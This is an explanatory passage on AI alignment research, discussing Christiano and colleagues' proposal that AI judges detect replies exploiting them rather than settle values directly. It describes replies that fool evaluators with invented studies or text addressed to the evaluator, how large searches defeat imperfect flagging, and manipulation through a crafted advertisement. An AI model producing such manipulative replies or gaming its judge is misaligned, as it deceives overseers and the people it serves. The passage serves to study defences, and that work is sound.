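An honest judge that can't settle what is good may still recognise that a reply is exploiting it. Christiano and colleagues separate these two abilities using what they call narrow questions, which people already understand and which have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knows what happened. One example is whether the person on camera is the one who was there yesterday or a double chosen to look the same. Whether an action is good is not a narrow question. As with the vault, the AI system only has to report the trick, not explain it. In the care home case, a judge might report that a reply seems convincing because it quotes an invented study or contains a sentence addressed to the evaluator.

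Suppose the judge flags 90% of the replies that would fool it. In the search through three million replies, the chance that one gets through falls from 95% to about 26%. But a search ten times larger, through 30 million, brings it back to 95%. If training also rewards replies that the judge doesn't flag, the share it flags is likely to fall below 90%.

Narrow questions also miss subtle manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer, and decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. No step in the person's deliberation looks wrong. As a defence, Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many possible versions of the person who saw different advertisements, all equally acceptable in advance. If only one version ends up wanting paperclips, that conclusion is suspect.

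A developer could adapt this to a judge by collecting many independently written replies on the care home and asking the judge, after each one, how much the father's wishes should count. A reply that moves the judge's answer far from the others deserves a closer look, but it may contain the one good argument. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar problem with their own defence. If people could reason well only in one kind of air, the few who breathed it would look like the exceptions. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to conditions close to those in which people have always lived.

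One advantage of flagging misleading replies over judging values directly is that a developer can create the labels. The developer can tell one model to write the most helpful reply it can and another to win the judge's approval by any means, then reward the judge for identifying the second model's reply. This doesn't require knowing which reply reflective people would prefer. The labels are imperfect, because a model told to win approval may still write an honest reply. They also cover only the tricks that today's models can produce, so a judge trained on them could miss tricks that later models use.
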